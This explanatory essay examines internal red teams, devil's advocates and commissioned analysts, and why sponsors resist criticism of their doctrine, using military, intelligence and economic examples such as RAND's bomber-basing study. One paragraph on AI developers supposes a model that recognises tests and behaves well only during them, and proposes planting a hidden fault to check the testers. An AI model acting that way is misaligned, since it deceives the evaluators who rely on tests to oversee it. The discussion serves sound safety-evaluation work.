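# Internal red teams and dissent from the doctrine of the organisation that pays for them

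## What is an internal red team, and what counts as challenging the doctrine?

An internal red team is a group that an organisation appoints to attack or criticise its own plans, products or reasoning. Armies use red teams to look for weaknesses in war plans, companies use them to break into their own computer networks, and developers of artificial intelligence use them to elicit harmful behaviour from their models before customers or criminals do. The sponsor is the organisation, or the leader within it, that commissions and pays for this work. A commissioned analyst is anyone the sponsor pays to examine its plans, products or beliefs, including members of red teams and advisory boards, staff researchers and hired consultants.

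A devil's advocate is someone a group assigns to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe about it. The name comes from the Roman Catholic Church, which appointed an advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Friendly Fire*, a review of a book on red teaming, dates this practice to the 13th century, while The Strategy Bridge's *Advocatus Diaboli*, a review of the same book, dates it to the 16th. "Red team" is a Cold War term, from war games in which one team played the "red" enemy against "blue" friendly forces.

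That origin still causes confusion, because impersonating an enemy and criticising one's own side are different jobs. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, used "red team" for both. It included stand-ins for an adversary, devil's advocates, and boards of experienced people who give a leader independent judgement. By its account, an enterprise sets up all of these to challenge that same enterprise. The definition is broad enough to include soldiers who play the opposing force in a training exercise and may never question a belief held at headquarters, so the name is a poor guide to whether a team challenges doctrine.

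### Doctrine in an army, a company and an AI developer

In an armed service, doctrine is first of all a set of published manuals. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* (2017), the central US manual for planning operations that involve several services, describes its guidance as "authoritative". Commanders follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. This exception gives no discretion to a staff analyst who thinks the manual is mistaken.

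The manuals are based on beliefs about how wars go, many of which nobody has written down as rules. Doctrine in the wider sense, which is the sense that matters for internal critics, means the settled beliefs that a sponsor's plans or products depend on.

Companies have doctrine in this sense, though they seldom use the word. The Defense Science Board gave as examples the beliefs that customers are too loyal to leave and that the company's product is better than its rival's. A company can check the belief about products by taking the rival's product apart and talking to customers. Proving that a rival's way of bringing out new products gives it a real advantage is much harder. According to the Board, very good companies in pharmaceuticals, cars and mobile telephones recognised such an advantage far too late.

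An AI developer's safety doctrine is the claim that its training, tests and safety policy together keep the risk from its models acceptable. Each part can fail separately. Training may leave a model with unintended aims, the tests may miss them, and the policy may set the wrong threshold for acceptable risk.

### Testing within the doctrine and testing the doctrine

Much doctrine amounts to a claim that an organisation is safe enough if its plan or product passes certain tests. An analyst works within the doctrine by checking whether the plan or product passes, for example by asking whether an enemy can defeat the plan or a user can break the model. Challenging the doctrine means asking whether passing those tests would show that the organisation is safe enough.

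*Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction for the military. Gerber is a researcher at RAND, a policy research institute, and served in 2012–2013 on the red team of US Central Command, one of the regional headquarters that draw up American war plans. A wargame tests a plan against the enemy's possible moves to find faults in its execution, while red teaming, as she uses the term, tests the assumptions behind the plan. A plan can do well in a wargame and still rest on a false belief about what an allied army can do.

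The attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 shows that planners can test a plan without challenging the doctrine behind it. Japanese officers war-gamed the attack, and it succeeded by their chosen measure, sinking or disabling most of the American battleships. They chose that measure because their doctrine held that battleship fleets decide a naval war and aircraft carriers support them. According to the Defense Science Board, the planners never examined that belief or the choice of targets that followed from it. The American carriers were away and escaped. The harbour's workshops, dry docks and oil stores survived largely intact, and the US Navy recovered quickly. Losing the base would have forced it back to the West Coast. This account is open to dispute, because a navy that launched the raid from carriers must have seen some value in them, and the Board was writing six decades later. But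 its point about the targets stands, because more rehearsals of how to hit battleships would not have tested whether they were the right targets.

Suppose an AI developer wants to show that its model will not help anyone make a nerve agent. Red teamers spend weeks writing prompts to get instructions out of it, engineers retrain the model against every prompt that worked, and in the last round nothing works. All of this work stays within the doctrine. To test the doctrine itself, an analyst would accept that nothing worked and ask whether a model that had learned to recognise tests, and behaved well only during them, would have produced the same result. One way to find out is to deliberately train a model to have a hidden fault, put it through the developer's ordinary tests, and see whether the testers catch it. If they do not, every earlier pass is weaker evidence of safety, including the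 passes of models already on sale.

No sharp line separates finding bugs from challenging the doctrine. A single successful attack on a model exposes a bug. But if red teamers break every retrained version within a day, that casts doubt on the belief that retraining fixes such faults. A team hired to find bugs then has evidence against its sponsor's doctrine, which it may or may not be allowed to report.

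In *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, Zenko draws on what he heard in the six months after he published a book on red teams. He reports that senior leaders would let a red team examine workflow or the organisation's structure, but became resistant when it turned to the underlying vision, analogies and assumptions. This is one well-placed observer's impression from interviews and talks, not a survey. Zenko also separates "vulnerability probe" red teaming, such as a staged break-in, from "decision-support" red teaming, which offers a leader alternative analysis. A break-in test normally stays within the doctrine. Decision support can too, because a team can spend years improving plans without questioning their premises.

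The Defense Science Board drew a related distinction between red teams for a project and red teams for a whole enterprise. A project team questions assumptions about design rules, cost, time and quality, and a programme manager can sponsor it. An enterprise team questions the organisation's values and its capacity to change, and needs the chief executive, the Secretary or the board of directors as its sponsor. But the leaders at that level may themselves be the problem. The Board noted that senior leaders "not infrequently" have to change their behaviour or their jobs because of such a review, and that some of them turn on the leader of the red team.

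### Where a challenge can fail

A challenge to doctrine can fail at four points: the organisation can forbid the question, withhold the information, suppress the finding, or ignore it.

A narrow remit is enough to rule out a question. The Defense Science Board listed phrases used to do this in meetings, including "it is outside our mandate" and "they won't stand for it". Official definitions can have the same effect. Lieutenant Colonel Brendan Mulvaney, who directed the red team of the Commandant of the US Marine Corps, warned about this in *Don’t box in the red team* (Armed Forces Journal, 2012). The services were about to write red teaming into their joint doctrine, and he feared that they would describe it as a tool for understanding foreign populations and enemies, which would exclude questions about their own side.

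People can withhold information from a red team without acting in bad faith. At the US Missile Defense Agency, some red teams looked for weaknesses in the defensive system, which required a continuous and detailed exchange with the people building it. The Defense Science Board had the impression that the agency, despite good intentions, had found this exchange hard to achieve and keep up.

The war game that the Japanese Combined Fleet held in May 1942, a month before its defeat at Midway, is an example of suppression by both the presiding officer and the critics themselves. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. Many officers from the operational forces left dissatisfied, mainly because they thought the plan underestimated the enemy, but they kept their reservations to themselves.

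In 2013, Central Command's planners heard their red team's findings but did not use them. The command's plans for Afghanistan and Syria assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban once the international mission ended, and that President Assad's government would soon collapse. The red team disputed both assumptions. Gerber writes that planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no clear process for turning them into contingency plans without an explicit order, no incentive to complicate their work, and no duty to present the alternatives to decision-makers. Her account calls for some caution because she is describing her own team's foresight, but later events supported the team's doubts. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024.

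The remedy depends on which of the four has happened. For example, better access to data doesn't help a team if nobody has to answer its report. Gerber's own proposal addresses only the last point. It would require planners to take the red team's findings to the commander and record their reasons for setting any aside.

### What makes a critic more or less independent

Independence comes in degrees, and it helps to break it into five plainer questions.

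- Who hires and pays the critic? The Defense Science Board describes an engineer on a red team who has trouble contradicting the Chief Engineer, for whom he has worked and will work again. By contrast, Congress created the 1998 commission on the ballistic missile threat by law. The commission studied the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions. The Board thought it perhaps the most influential outside red team that the missile defence programme had known. (The commission's chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, was by then the Secretary of Defense to whom the Board reported.)
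- Who sets the question? Members of the Board's task force recalled that, when they served on red teams themselves, they rarely received a clear statement of the objective. A vague brief sounds like freedom. In practice it tempts a team to guess what the sponsor wants to hear, which the Board treats as a self-inflicted form of capture, the process by which a critic comes to serve the people whose work it should be checking.
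- Who controls the data?
- Who approves release? A manager who must sign off a report can soften it without ever forbidding it.
- Who receives the report? Mulvaney, in Armed Forces Journal, put a red team's value down to its independence, its free licence to challenge the organisation, and its direct contact with a commander who trusts it. The methods mattered less to him, since any staff officer can learn them.

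A red team can have considerable independence and still not challenge the doctrine. Since the early 1970s the US Navy has run a security programme that looks for ways an enemy might threaten its missile-carrying submarines. The Defense Science Board credits the programme's long life to stable funding, competent people, access to the details of the submarine programme, freedom to criticise, and a direct line to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who can order corrections. But the team studies what is technically feasible, not whether the doctrine is right. The Navy could also use the findings to hunt other countries' submarines, and a sponsor may find it easier to grant independence when it can use the bad news.

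### What Joint Doctrine Note 1-16 asks for

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff set out how a red team should be independent in Joint Doctrine Note 1-16, *Command Red Team*, of 16 May 2016. Inside Defense, a trade publication, quotes the Note's purpose as guidance on using such a team in joint planning, analysis and decision making. According to the passage quoted in Secrecy News' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* (2016), red teams should be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate from the intelligence function", so that the institutional pressures on intelligence analysts do not also shape the red team's work. The Joint Chiefs also ask that the red team's reports go through different reviewers from the intelligence staff's, even when both study the same problem. Secrecy News reports that the Note makes independence from the main planners a prerequisite too.

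The Note is not binding, and the separation it describes is from the red team's colleagues, the analysts and planners. A command red team still works for the commander, who sponsors it and may be the person most attached to the plan. Of the five questions above, the Note is most relevant to who approves release.

Oren (2026) finds in *Maximize Your Returns* that American red teams are now mostly inside intelligence sections, and that their members are intelligence officers, civilians and sergeants, few of whom have had red-team training. The Army closed its red-team school in 2021.

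### What separation costs

A critic who stands apart from the work sees less of it and knows less about it. The Defense Science Board thought that running a red team well largely meant managing the trade-off between independence and interaction. The bureaucracy captures a team that is too close to it. But a team too far from the decisions becomes marginal or turns into "just another sideline critic", and the Board noted that the Defense Department already had plenty of unpaid ones.

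Some red teams are deliberately denied inside knowledge. In 1992 a Defense Science Board task force raised the concern that crude countermeasures to missile defence might not be getting enough attention, and the American missile defence organisation of the day later set up a red team programme in response. It gave each team of about half a dozen young officers and civilian engineers a problem, commercial software and standard machine tools, but no classified information. The team had to design, and often build, something that would defeat an American defensive system. A team that knew the system's secrets would have been a bad judge of what an outsider could manage. The programme ran more than a dozen of these missions, with a new team each time, and several of the devices flew in tests. Even so, the Board could not tell whether any of this work had much impact on the wider missile defence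 programme.

Testing a doctrine usually takes inside knowledge. To argue that clean test results do not show safety, an analyst needs to know how the testers built the tests, what they left out and which awkward results they explained away. The people who know this are the ones whose belief is in question. Zenko's book, as quoted in The Strategy Bridge's review, asks for red teamers who are "outside and objective, but inside and aware". The Navy's submarine programme came close to this by sharing its details with a team that answered to somebody else. The Defense Science Board observed that the level of access can vary from one red team to the next. For a commissioned analyst, the sponsor normally decides that level.

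## Why would an organisation pay for criticism and then resist it?

A critic can give a sponsor information, insurance against disaster, and legitimacy with outsiders. American intelligence chiefs wanted the information after October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and no American agency had given a clear warning. Three weeks after the war began, William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, told Henry Kissinger that the agencies needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) reports that Colby accepted Kissinger's view that the analysts' interpretation of the facts was a bigger problem than missing facts. Someone paid to interpret the same facts differently might have corrected that problem, which collecting more facts would not have done.

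An organisation may also pay for criticism as insurance, since even a critic who is probably wrong can be worth paying. If the critic has a one in ten chance of being right, a precaution makes sense whenever the disaster would cost more than ten times as much as the precaution. A former head of CIA analysis, who had little enthusiasm for devil's advocates, told Colby's staff that any merit in the idea lay in cases where the minority view, if it came true, would have very serious consequences for the United States. Later in the decade an official paper defended the Strategic Warning Staff, a unit that challenged the prevailing view, as the Director's "insurance" against another Pearl Harbor.

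A sponsor can gain legitimacy from criticism without heeding it. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, describes how this happened over Vietnam in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968). By his account, once George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and periodically asked him to speak. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, the others could feel they had given the case against escalation a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters, and he included himself, since his White House superior used to introduce him as his "favorite dove".

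The administration also used its doubters to deal with the public. Thomson's senior colleague on East Asia, who had doubts of his own, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations, drafting replies to prominent critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. The doubters had orders to keep such people away from the policy-makers. A known doubter was good at this work because the visitors believed him. A sponsor who wants legitimacy therefore has a reason to hire a real dissenter, even without any particular reason to act on what the dissenter says. Thomson, who was writing as a participant with regrets, allowed that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet.

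### Why agreement pays

Suppose a manager hires an analyst to look into a question and has no way to check the answer, but has her own opinion based on other evidence. A careful answer is more likely to match her opinion than a careless guess, so she treats a match as a sign of hard work and rewards it. An analyst who has some idea of her opinion then has a reason to shade the report towards it. Prendergast (1993) formalised this in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*. In the model, the pressure to conform comes from the firm's need to motivate people whose work it must judge subjectively, so it arises even if nobody is vain or vindictive. A firm may therefore do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for more honesty.

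Other economists have disputed how general the problem is. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz argue that a well-designed contract can get both effort and truthful reports from the worker. But much of what a commissioned analyst hopes for, such as the next posting or a renewed consultancy, is never written into a contract. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that firms run by yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem is in government, where no market corrects it. The market's correction works only if losses arrive in time for someone to learn from them. The Defense Science Board's examples of very good companies that recognised a rival's advantage far too late suggest that losses often don't arrive in time.

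Prendergast's analyst wants to please the sponsor. Another problem arises when the analyst wants a different decision from the one the sponsor would make if fully informed. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the better-informed side will then report only a range in which the truth lies, not the exact value. In their simplest case, applied to a red team, a plan's risk lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the analyst knows the value. The sponsor wants precautions to match the risk, but the analyst, whose career depends on the plan, wants them lower by a fixed amount, *b*. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the precautions taken and the level it wants.

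If the sponsor took exact figures at face value, the analyst would understate each one, and the sponsor, knowing this, would stop believing them. Vague reports can survive. When *b* is 0.1, the analyst can credibly report only that the risk is below 0.7 or that it is above 0.7, and the sponsor responds with the middle of the range, 0.35 or 0.85. An analyst who knows that the risk is exactly 0.7 would like precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses. Anyone who knows of a lower risk prefers to report "low", and anyone who knows of a higher one prefers to report "high", so both reports are believable. In general, the greatest possible number of distinct reports is the largest whole number *N* for which

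2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

That allows seven different reports when *b* is 0.01, three when it is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. Once *b* reaches 0.25 there is only one, so the sponsor learns nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

The result is the same if the analyst leans towards alarm. A sponsor who knows that the analyst always wants more caution than the sponsor does will rightly discount the analyst's warnings. Hiring a professional sceptic therefore doesn't guarantee that the sponsor will learn anything.

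Even an adviser who shares nearly all of the sponsor's aims may slant the advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows how good several projects are and wants the sponsor to adopt one of them, while the sponsor could also reject them all. When rejecting them all is fairly attractive to the sponsor, the adviser leans towards whichever project looks better on its face, even where both sides would gain more from a different one. A red team that has to propose alternatives is in a similar position, and has a reason to offer one the sponsor will accept.

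### An illustration with numbers

In an invented case, a sponsor and an analyst both start out 70% confident that a doctrine is sound. The analyst then runs a type of study that is right 80% of the time, and the result is that the doctrine is unsound.

Out of 100 doctrines like this one, 70 would be sound and 30 unsound. Such a study would give an adverse result for 14 of the sound doctrines and 24 of the unsound ones, or 38 in all. After an adverse result, the analyst's confidence in the doctrine should therefore fall from 0.7 to 14/38, or about 0.37.

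Now for the analyst's pay. With probability *q*, the truth comes out while it can still affect the analyst's career, and the sponsor pays if the report was right. If the truth doesn't come out, the sponsor, who still believes in the doctrine, pays for agreement. Taking the payment as 1, an analyst who reports the adverse result can expect 0.63*q*. An analyst who conceals it and endorses the doctrine can expect 0.37*q* from the cases where the truth emerges, and a further 1 − *q* from the cases where it does not. Candour pays only if

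0.63*q* > 0.37*q* + (1 − *q*),

that is, if *q* is above about 0.79.

Better evidence is of limited help. The inequality holds only if the analyst's chance of being right, multiplied by the chance that the truth comes out, exceeds one half. Even an analyst who was certain that the doctrine was unsound would need a better than even chance of seeing it exposed. Few beliefs about how a war would go are tested while the analyst is still in the job. Thomson estimated that a State Department desk officer held the post for two to four years.

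The sponsor in this example is stubborn. A sponsor who trusted the study would also drop to 0.37 and might be glad to have been told. But an analyst must decide what to report before knowing which kind of sponsor will read it, and a sponsor who sees only the conclusion can't easily tell a sound study from a poor one.

If somebody with no stake in the doctrine sets the analyst's pay, this judge can read the study and, when the truth has not come out, pay for a report that matches its results. The analyst then earns 0.63*q* + (1 − *q*) for candour and only 0.37*q* for concealment, so candour pays more at every value of *q*. A judge who can't follow the study can still help by paying the same sum for either report until the truth is known. Candour then earns more whenever *q* is above zero, but only by 0.26*q*, which is very little if the truth seldom emerges.

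A third kind of judge has no stake in the doctrine but shares the general belief that it is sound, and pays analysts for agreeing. The threshold stays at 0.79. In Prendergast's model, too, the manager gains nothing from being flattered, and the distortion comes from using an opinion as the standard. Having someone other than the sponsor pay the analyst is not enough if that person also judges reports against the accepted view.

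### Budgets, delay and paper trails

A doctrine also determines which units get money and which specialists get promoted, so a finding against it threatens people who never asked for the study. Thomson described a "curator mentality" at the State Department. The typical desk officer inherited a policy towards a country, saw it as his job to keep that policy intact for his successor, and was generally promoted for doing so. More senior people fell into what Thomson called the effectiveness trap. They stayed silent on one issue to keep their influence for the next, and they did not resign because resigning would have ended it. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, cites the sociologist Harold Wilensky's view that in almost every organisation not devoted to scholarship, "time subverts intelligence", because serving established doctrine takes precedence over knowledge in the long run.

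People may also avoid bad news because they can't bear it. In Bénabou's (2013) model in *Groupthink*, how people feel today depends partly on what they expect tomorrow, so they have a motive to ignore or forget warnings. Denial spreads when it harms others. If my colleagues' refusal to face a problem worsens my prospects, the truth becomes more painful for me, and I have more reason to look away. Denial that benefits others limits itself, because it makes the truth easier for them to face. Nobody in this model is trying to please a manager, so changing who pays the analyst would not by itself remove the problem.

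Another reason is that the losses from acting on criticism are easier to see than the benefits. When a company postpones a product for three months on a critic's advice, everyone notices, and the finance department can estimate the lost sales. If the delay prevents an accident, there is no accident to notice. Betts draws on the historian Avi Shlaim for a military example. If analysts predict an attack and the attacker calls it off because it has lost the element of surprise, the prediction turns out false and discredits the analysts.

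A false alarm also damages the credibility of whoever raised it. In May 1973 the Israeli command rated the chance of an attack higher than it would in October, and no attack came. Michael Handel, who studied the war, told Betts that the Chief of Staff, David Elazar, had been proved wrong in May and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Elazar was right in October but could not persuade his colleagues.

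Written criticism is also dangerous because the sponsor can't control who reads it. A rival can use an internal memorandum about a product's faults to win customers, and a plaintiff's lawyer can use it to show that the company knew about them. Government officials often fear that legislators will read it. American diplomats in China during the Second World War reported frankly on the Chinese Nationalists, and Senate committees later pilloried them for it. Thomson says that twenty years later the memory of this inhibited reporting on the Viet Cong's strengths, and that Frederick Nolting, the ambassador in Saigon, refused to sign off on such cables.

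Dissent can also disappear from the versions of a report that outsiders read. The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 concluded with confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to The Strategist's *Speaking truth to power*, a dissent appeared only in a footnote, which was missing from the executive summary for Congress and the declassified version for the public.

### The case for rejecting the critic

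Critics are often wrong. In the illustration above, 14 of the 38 adverse results are false alarms about a sound doctrine. If the sponsor is justifiably 90% confident in the doctrine instead of 70%, the same kind of study produces 26 adverse results in every 100 cases, and 18 of them are false alarms. A leader with a well-tested doctrine should therefore expect most adverse reports to be mistaken, even when honest and competent people write them. Betts repeats the story of a British Foreign Office researcher, in service from 1903 to 1950, who denied every prediction of war that the "worriers and fretters" brought him and boasted of having been wrong only twice. His overall forecasting record was excellent, but he had presumably failed to predict both world wars.

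Betts argues that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He counts devil's advocacy among the remedies that either are impractical, because leaders have so little time, or create new problems while solving old ones. During a brief stint in a junior post on the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work. Giving each side equal resources to argue its case also settles little, since it strengthens mistaken arguments as well as sound ones, and a leader who is not an expert has difficulty judging between experts who disagree.

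One official whom Colby's staff consulted in 1974 asked what anyone was supposed to do after a devil's advocate had put forward another position. The agencies could tell policy-makers to worry about it, but would have no basis for conceding that it was correct. Others thought the role pushed its holder towards more and more extreme positions, partly because everyone knew he was acting a part. George Carver, who headed the national intelligence officers responsible for the main estimates, wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it was "rash to make the assumption that they are invariably wrong". A person whose job is to object will object to good estimates too, and each objection takes up the time of people who know the subject better.

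Richard Shryock, who ran the staff's postmortem studies, answered the complaint about knowledge by saying that the value of a challenge lay in its different perspective. He therefore wanted a challenger who did not share the experts' preconceptions or read all the current reporting. This is a good reason to let an outsider ask questions, but a weaker reason to accept the outsider's answers, particularly where the experts have already considered the point and can say why it fails.

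Some critics also have aims of their own. In 1976 the CIA let outside panels, known as B Teams, compete with its analysts on Soviet missile accuracy, Soviet air defence and Soviet strategic objectives. By Marchio's account, the panels on accuracy and air defence worked constructively and without publicity. The panel on objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, produced a long polemic against the agency's analysts, which promptly leaked. Argyres and Mui's *Rules of engagement, credibility and the political economy of organizational dissent* uses a game-theoretic model in which dissent brings useful information but also lets members of an organisation act opportunistically. In the model, rules that limit dissent to logical argument and are balanced between the parties can secure more of the benefit with less of the risk.

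Too much disagreement can also damage execution. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a leader who chooses a project and a subordinate who carries it out. If they favour different projects, the leader has more reason to choose on the evidence, since a sceptical subordinate will not work hard on a project chosen just because the leader likes it. This gives the subordinate more reason to believe the chosen project is good. But a subordinate who dislikes the project works less hard on it, and past some point that loss outweighs the gain. This is a reason not to fill a department with people who oppose its work. It applies less to a commissioned analyst, who reports before the decision and does not carry it out, unless the report circulates among those who do.

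In an earlier study of companies, *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (2005), the same economists counted senior executives as independent of the chief executive if they had joined the firm first. Firms with a smaller share of independent executives tended to have more managerial slack and lower profits. This suggests many firms have too little internal disagreement, although part of the link could come from poor performance reducing independence, since a new chief executive in a struggling company often replaces senior executives.

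### Telling justified rejection from self-protection

Analysts who believe that superiors have bent their findings to suit a policy call this politicisation, but their complaint alone is weak evidence that it happened. A review in The American Interest (2007) of a later book by Betts cites him quoting the intelligence veteran Mark Lowenthal, who said that those who make the charge are sometimes simply the "losers in bureaucratic battles". The reviewer, who had worked in intelligence, had shared this scepticism, because an aggrieved author can easily mistake an editor's criticism for political pressure. Betts had to rethink the subject after the Iraq estimate.

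Outcomes are also an unreliable guide to whether a sponsor was right to reject a warning, since a sponsor can be right to reject one that later comes true if the evidence at the time was poor. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, takes from Betts the proposition that accurate signals are always in the pipeline before a major failure. After any disaster, therefore, someone can find the memorandum that predicted it, but nobody looks for the equally confident memoranda that predicted disasters that never came.

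How a sponsor handles a critical report helps show whether its objections are sound. A sponsor with good grounds can name the step in the argument that fails, such as a bad measurement, an overlooked fact or a precaution more burdensome than the risk justifies. Complaints about the critic's tone, timing or remit do not show that the argument is wrong. A second check is whether the sponsor would have rejected a favourable study with the same weakness. For example, a sponsor that dismisses a critical study for having a sample of only twelve should not accept a sample of that size as evidence for clearing the product. Disagreeing with a finding does not justify removing it from the file, cutting it from the summary or moving its author to another job.

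Over many reports, the sponsor's record of responses also becomes evidence. In the illustration, 24 of every 38 adverse results are correct. A sponsor who rejects one of the 38 may be using good judgement, but one who rejects them all has stopped distinguishing correct results from incorrect ones. This test needs many comparable reports, but most organisations commission only a few serious challenges to any one doctrine.

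The American agencies' debate over a devil's advocate shows how mixed the motives can be. The objections had substance, and Carver conceded that papers with near-unanimous support, or on which an error could be disastrous, needed special care. But Colby's staff had gathered opinions mainly from current and former heads of the offices that a challenger would check, who preferred to leave the questioning to those offices. The staff observed that the arrangements least likely to have a real effect were generally the ones managers found most acceptable. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, who oversaw the staff, sent Colby a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate on papers that were unusually important, plainly controversial or dangerous if wrong, and the holder of Carver's post would decide when to appoint one. Marchio found no record that Colby made a decision on it.

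## Have commissioned analysts ever changed a military sponsor's doctrine?

Commissioned analysts have changed a military sponsor's doctrine, at least in part. In the early 1950s the US Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for bomber bases. The analysts concluded that a surprise attack could wreck most of the bombers before they took off. Air Force planners had assumed they would have time to strike first. Over the following decade the Air Force came to plan for surviving an attack and striking back, although it rejected the arrangement of bases RAND recommended.

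RAND owed its position to General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War and wanted to keep the help of civilian scientists afterwards. Project RAND started work in 1946 as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, quotes the contract's promise of "independent objective analyses". Within two years Douglas's managers had concluded that the company could lose aircraft orders because housing the Air Force's adviser looked like a conflict of interest. The researchers were also uneasy, and in 1948 RAND became a separate non-profit corporation, with a large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation.

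According to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), a volume of anniversary essays, the founders gave RAND a mandate covering nearly everything that concerned the Air Force, with an emphasis on the long term. Its analysts had ready access to decision-makers but were to stay clear of the service's doctrine and advocacy, and RAND would choose its own subjects as far as possible. This is RAND's own favourable account of its founding, but the contract and RAND's later conduct support it fairly well.

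RAND's freedom didn't guarantee good work. For its first large study of strategic bombing, Edwin Paxson and his colleagues compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs and recommended a huge fleet of cheap aircraft like those of the Second World War. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots who wanted a much more advanced bomber, hated the recommendation. Hounshell explains that they also had good reasons to reject it. Paxson's team had assumed a campaign of a single strike, looked for the most damage per dollar, and ignored how little material the United States had for atomic bombs. After a second disappointing study, on air defence, RAND gave up trying to build a complete science of air warfare and turned to narrower problems, including where to base the bombers.

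### The bomber-basing study

The first generation of jet bombers couldn't reach the Soviet Union from the United States without refuelling, so the Air Force planned to fight from overseas bases. In 1951 it asked RAND where to put new ones. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst who contributed to the anniversary essays, writes that the planners expected a list of sites that would make the bombers as effective as possible, implicitly in a first strike. They assumed they would have enough warning of a Soviet attack to get their bombers away in time.

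Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study, asked how much of the bomber force could still fight if the Soviet Union attacked first. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), usually known as R-266, started from the force that the Air Force had planned for 1956. It consisted mainly of about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and their reconnaissance versions, with some 300 of the heavier B-36s and about one wing of B-52s. In peacetime, most of these aircraft would be kept at 30 bases in the United States. When war began, nearly all the combat-ready medium-bomber wings would fly to about 70 overseas bases, operating from roughly half and using the others as staging posts. About 720 tankers would support them.

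The analysts judged any base by four distances: to the targets, to the best points of entry through Soviet air defences, to the base's own source of supplies, and to the places from which Soviet bombers could attack it. These pull against each other. A base close to the targets saves fuel and tankers, but it is also close to the enemy and far from home. The analysts then imagined an atomic war in which both sides attacked at once, and asked which arrangement would let the Air Force destroy the most targets for the money. Besides the original plan, they compared four:

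- Bombers fight from bases overseas that are close to the Soviet Union.
- Bombers fight from bases overseas that are farther back.
- Bombers fight from the United States and refuel in the air.
- Bombers fight from the United States and land briefly overseas to refuel on the ground.

Wohlstetter and colleagues judged the original plan the worst. They expected most of the force to suffer serious damage on the ground, leaving less destructive power than any of the alternatives would. Overseas bases would benefit from better defences but would remain more vulnerable than bases in the United States, and the gap would widen sharply as Soviet weapons improved.

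Refuelling in the air greatly reduced this danger but was very expensive. RAND's working paper *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* gives figures for B-47s attacking Leningrad. A bomber could fly almost as many missions a month with ground refuelling (6.2) as with air refuelling (6.3). But each bomber, with its share of the refuelling bases or tankers, cost $17.2 million with ground refuelling and $63.2 million with air refuelling. A budget that bought 100 ground-refuelled bombers would buy only 27 air-refuelled ones. Even if Soviet attacks destroyed 70 of the 100 on the ground and none of the 27, the ground-refuelled force would still be slightly larger.

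This calculation covers one target and one set of assumptions, but it shows why the analysts preferred ground refuelling. A bomber would spend only a small fraction of its time at an overseas base, so few aircraft would usually be there when an attack came. The analysts also wanted the Air Force to keep some tankers, to supplement ground refuelling and in case the bases were lost. The bombers in the United States would still need protection, mainly through faster evacuation and earlier radar warning so that they could take off in time.

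The case for landing on vulnerable foreign airfields depends on the assumption of a fixed budget. If Congress would pay for as many tankers as the Air Force wanted, the cost per bomber would matter much less, and the case would be weaker.

### What the Air Force adopted

Wohlstetter's team had worked closely with its sponsor, visiting the bases of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, and getting help from its staff. A second group at RAND independently investigated the danger to bombers in the United States and reached the same conclusion. In 1953 Wohlstetter's team delivered a 32-page Top Secret summary to the Air Force's Deputy Chief of Staff for Development, and the full report of about 430 pages followed in 1954. Builder recalls that the researchers argued their case aggressively and made themselves unpopular with those who opposed it.

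Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a RAND history of research on defending and attacking air bases, credits the study with convincing Air Force leaders that the danger was urgent. But the Air Force then chose refuelling in the air, which RAND had thought too expensive. Its leaders believed, correctly, that the country would pay whatever nuclear striking power cost. The Soviet Union's hydrogen bomb had also made the proposed refuelling bases much more vulnerable, and General Curtis LeMay, who headed Strategic Air Command, wanted more B-52s and freedom from bases abroad. The Air Force was probably right to reject RAND's recommendation, even though it accepted the warning behind it.

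The Air Force eventually settled on other measures: early warning, interceptor aircraft, keeping part of the bomber force on alert, and spreading the bombers across more bases. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956), a sequel about bombers based in the United States, recommended 50 linked measures to give more warning, get more aircraft off the ground, and help the command recover from an attack.

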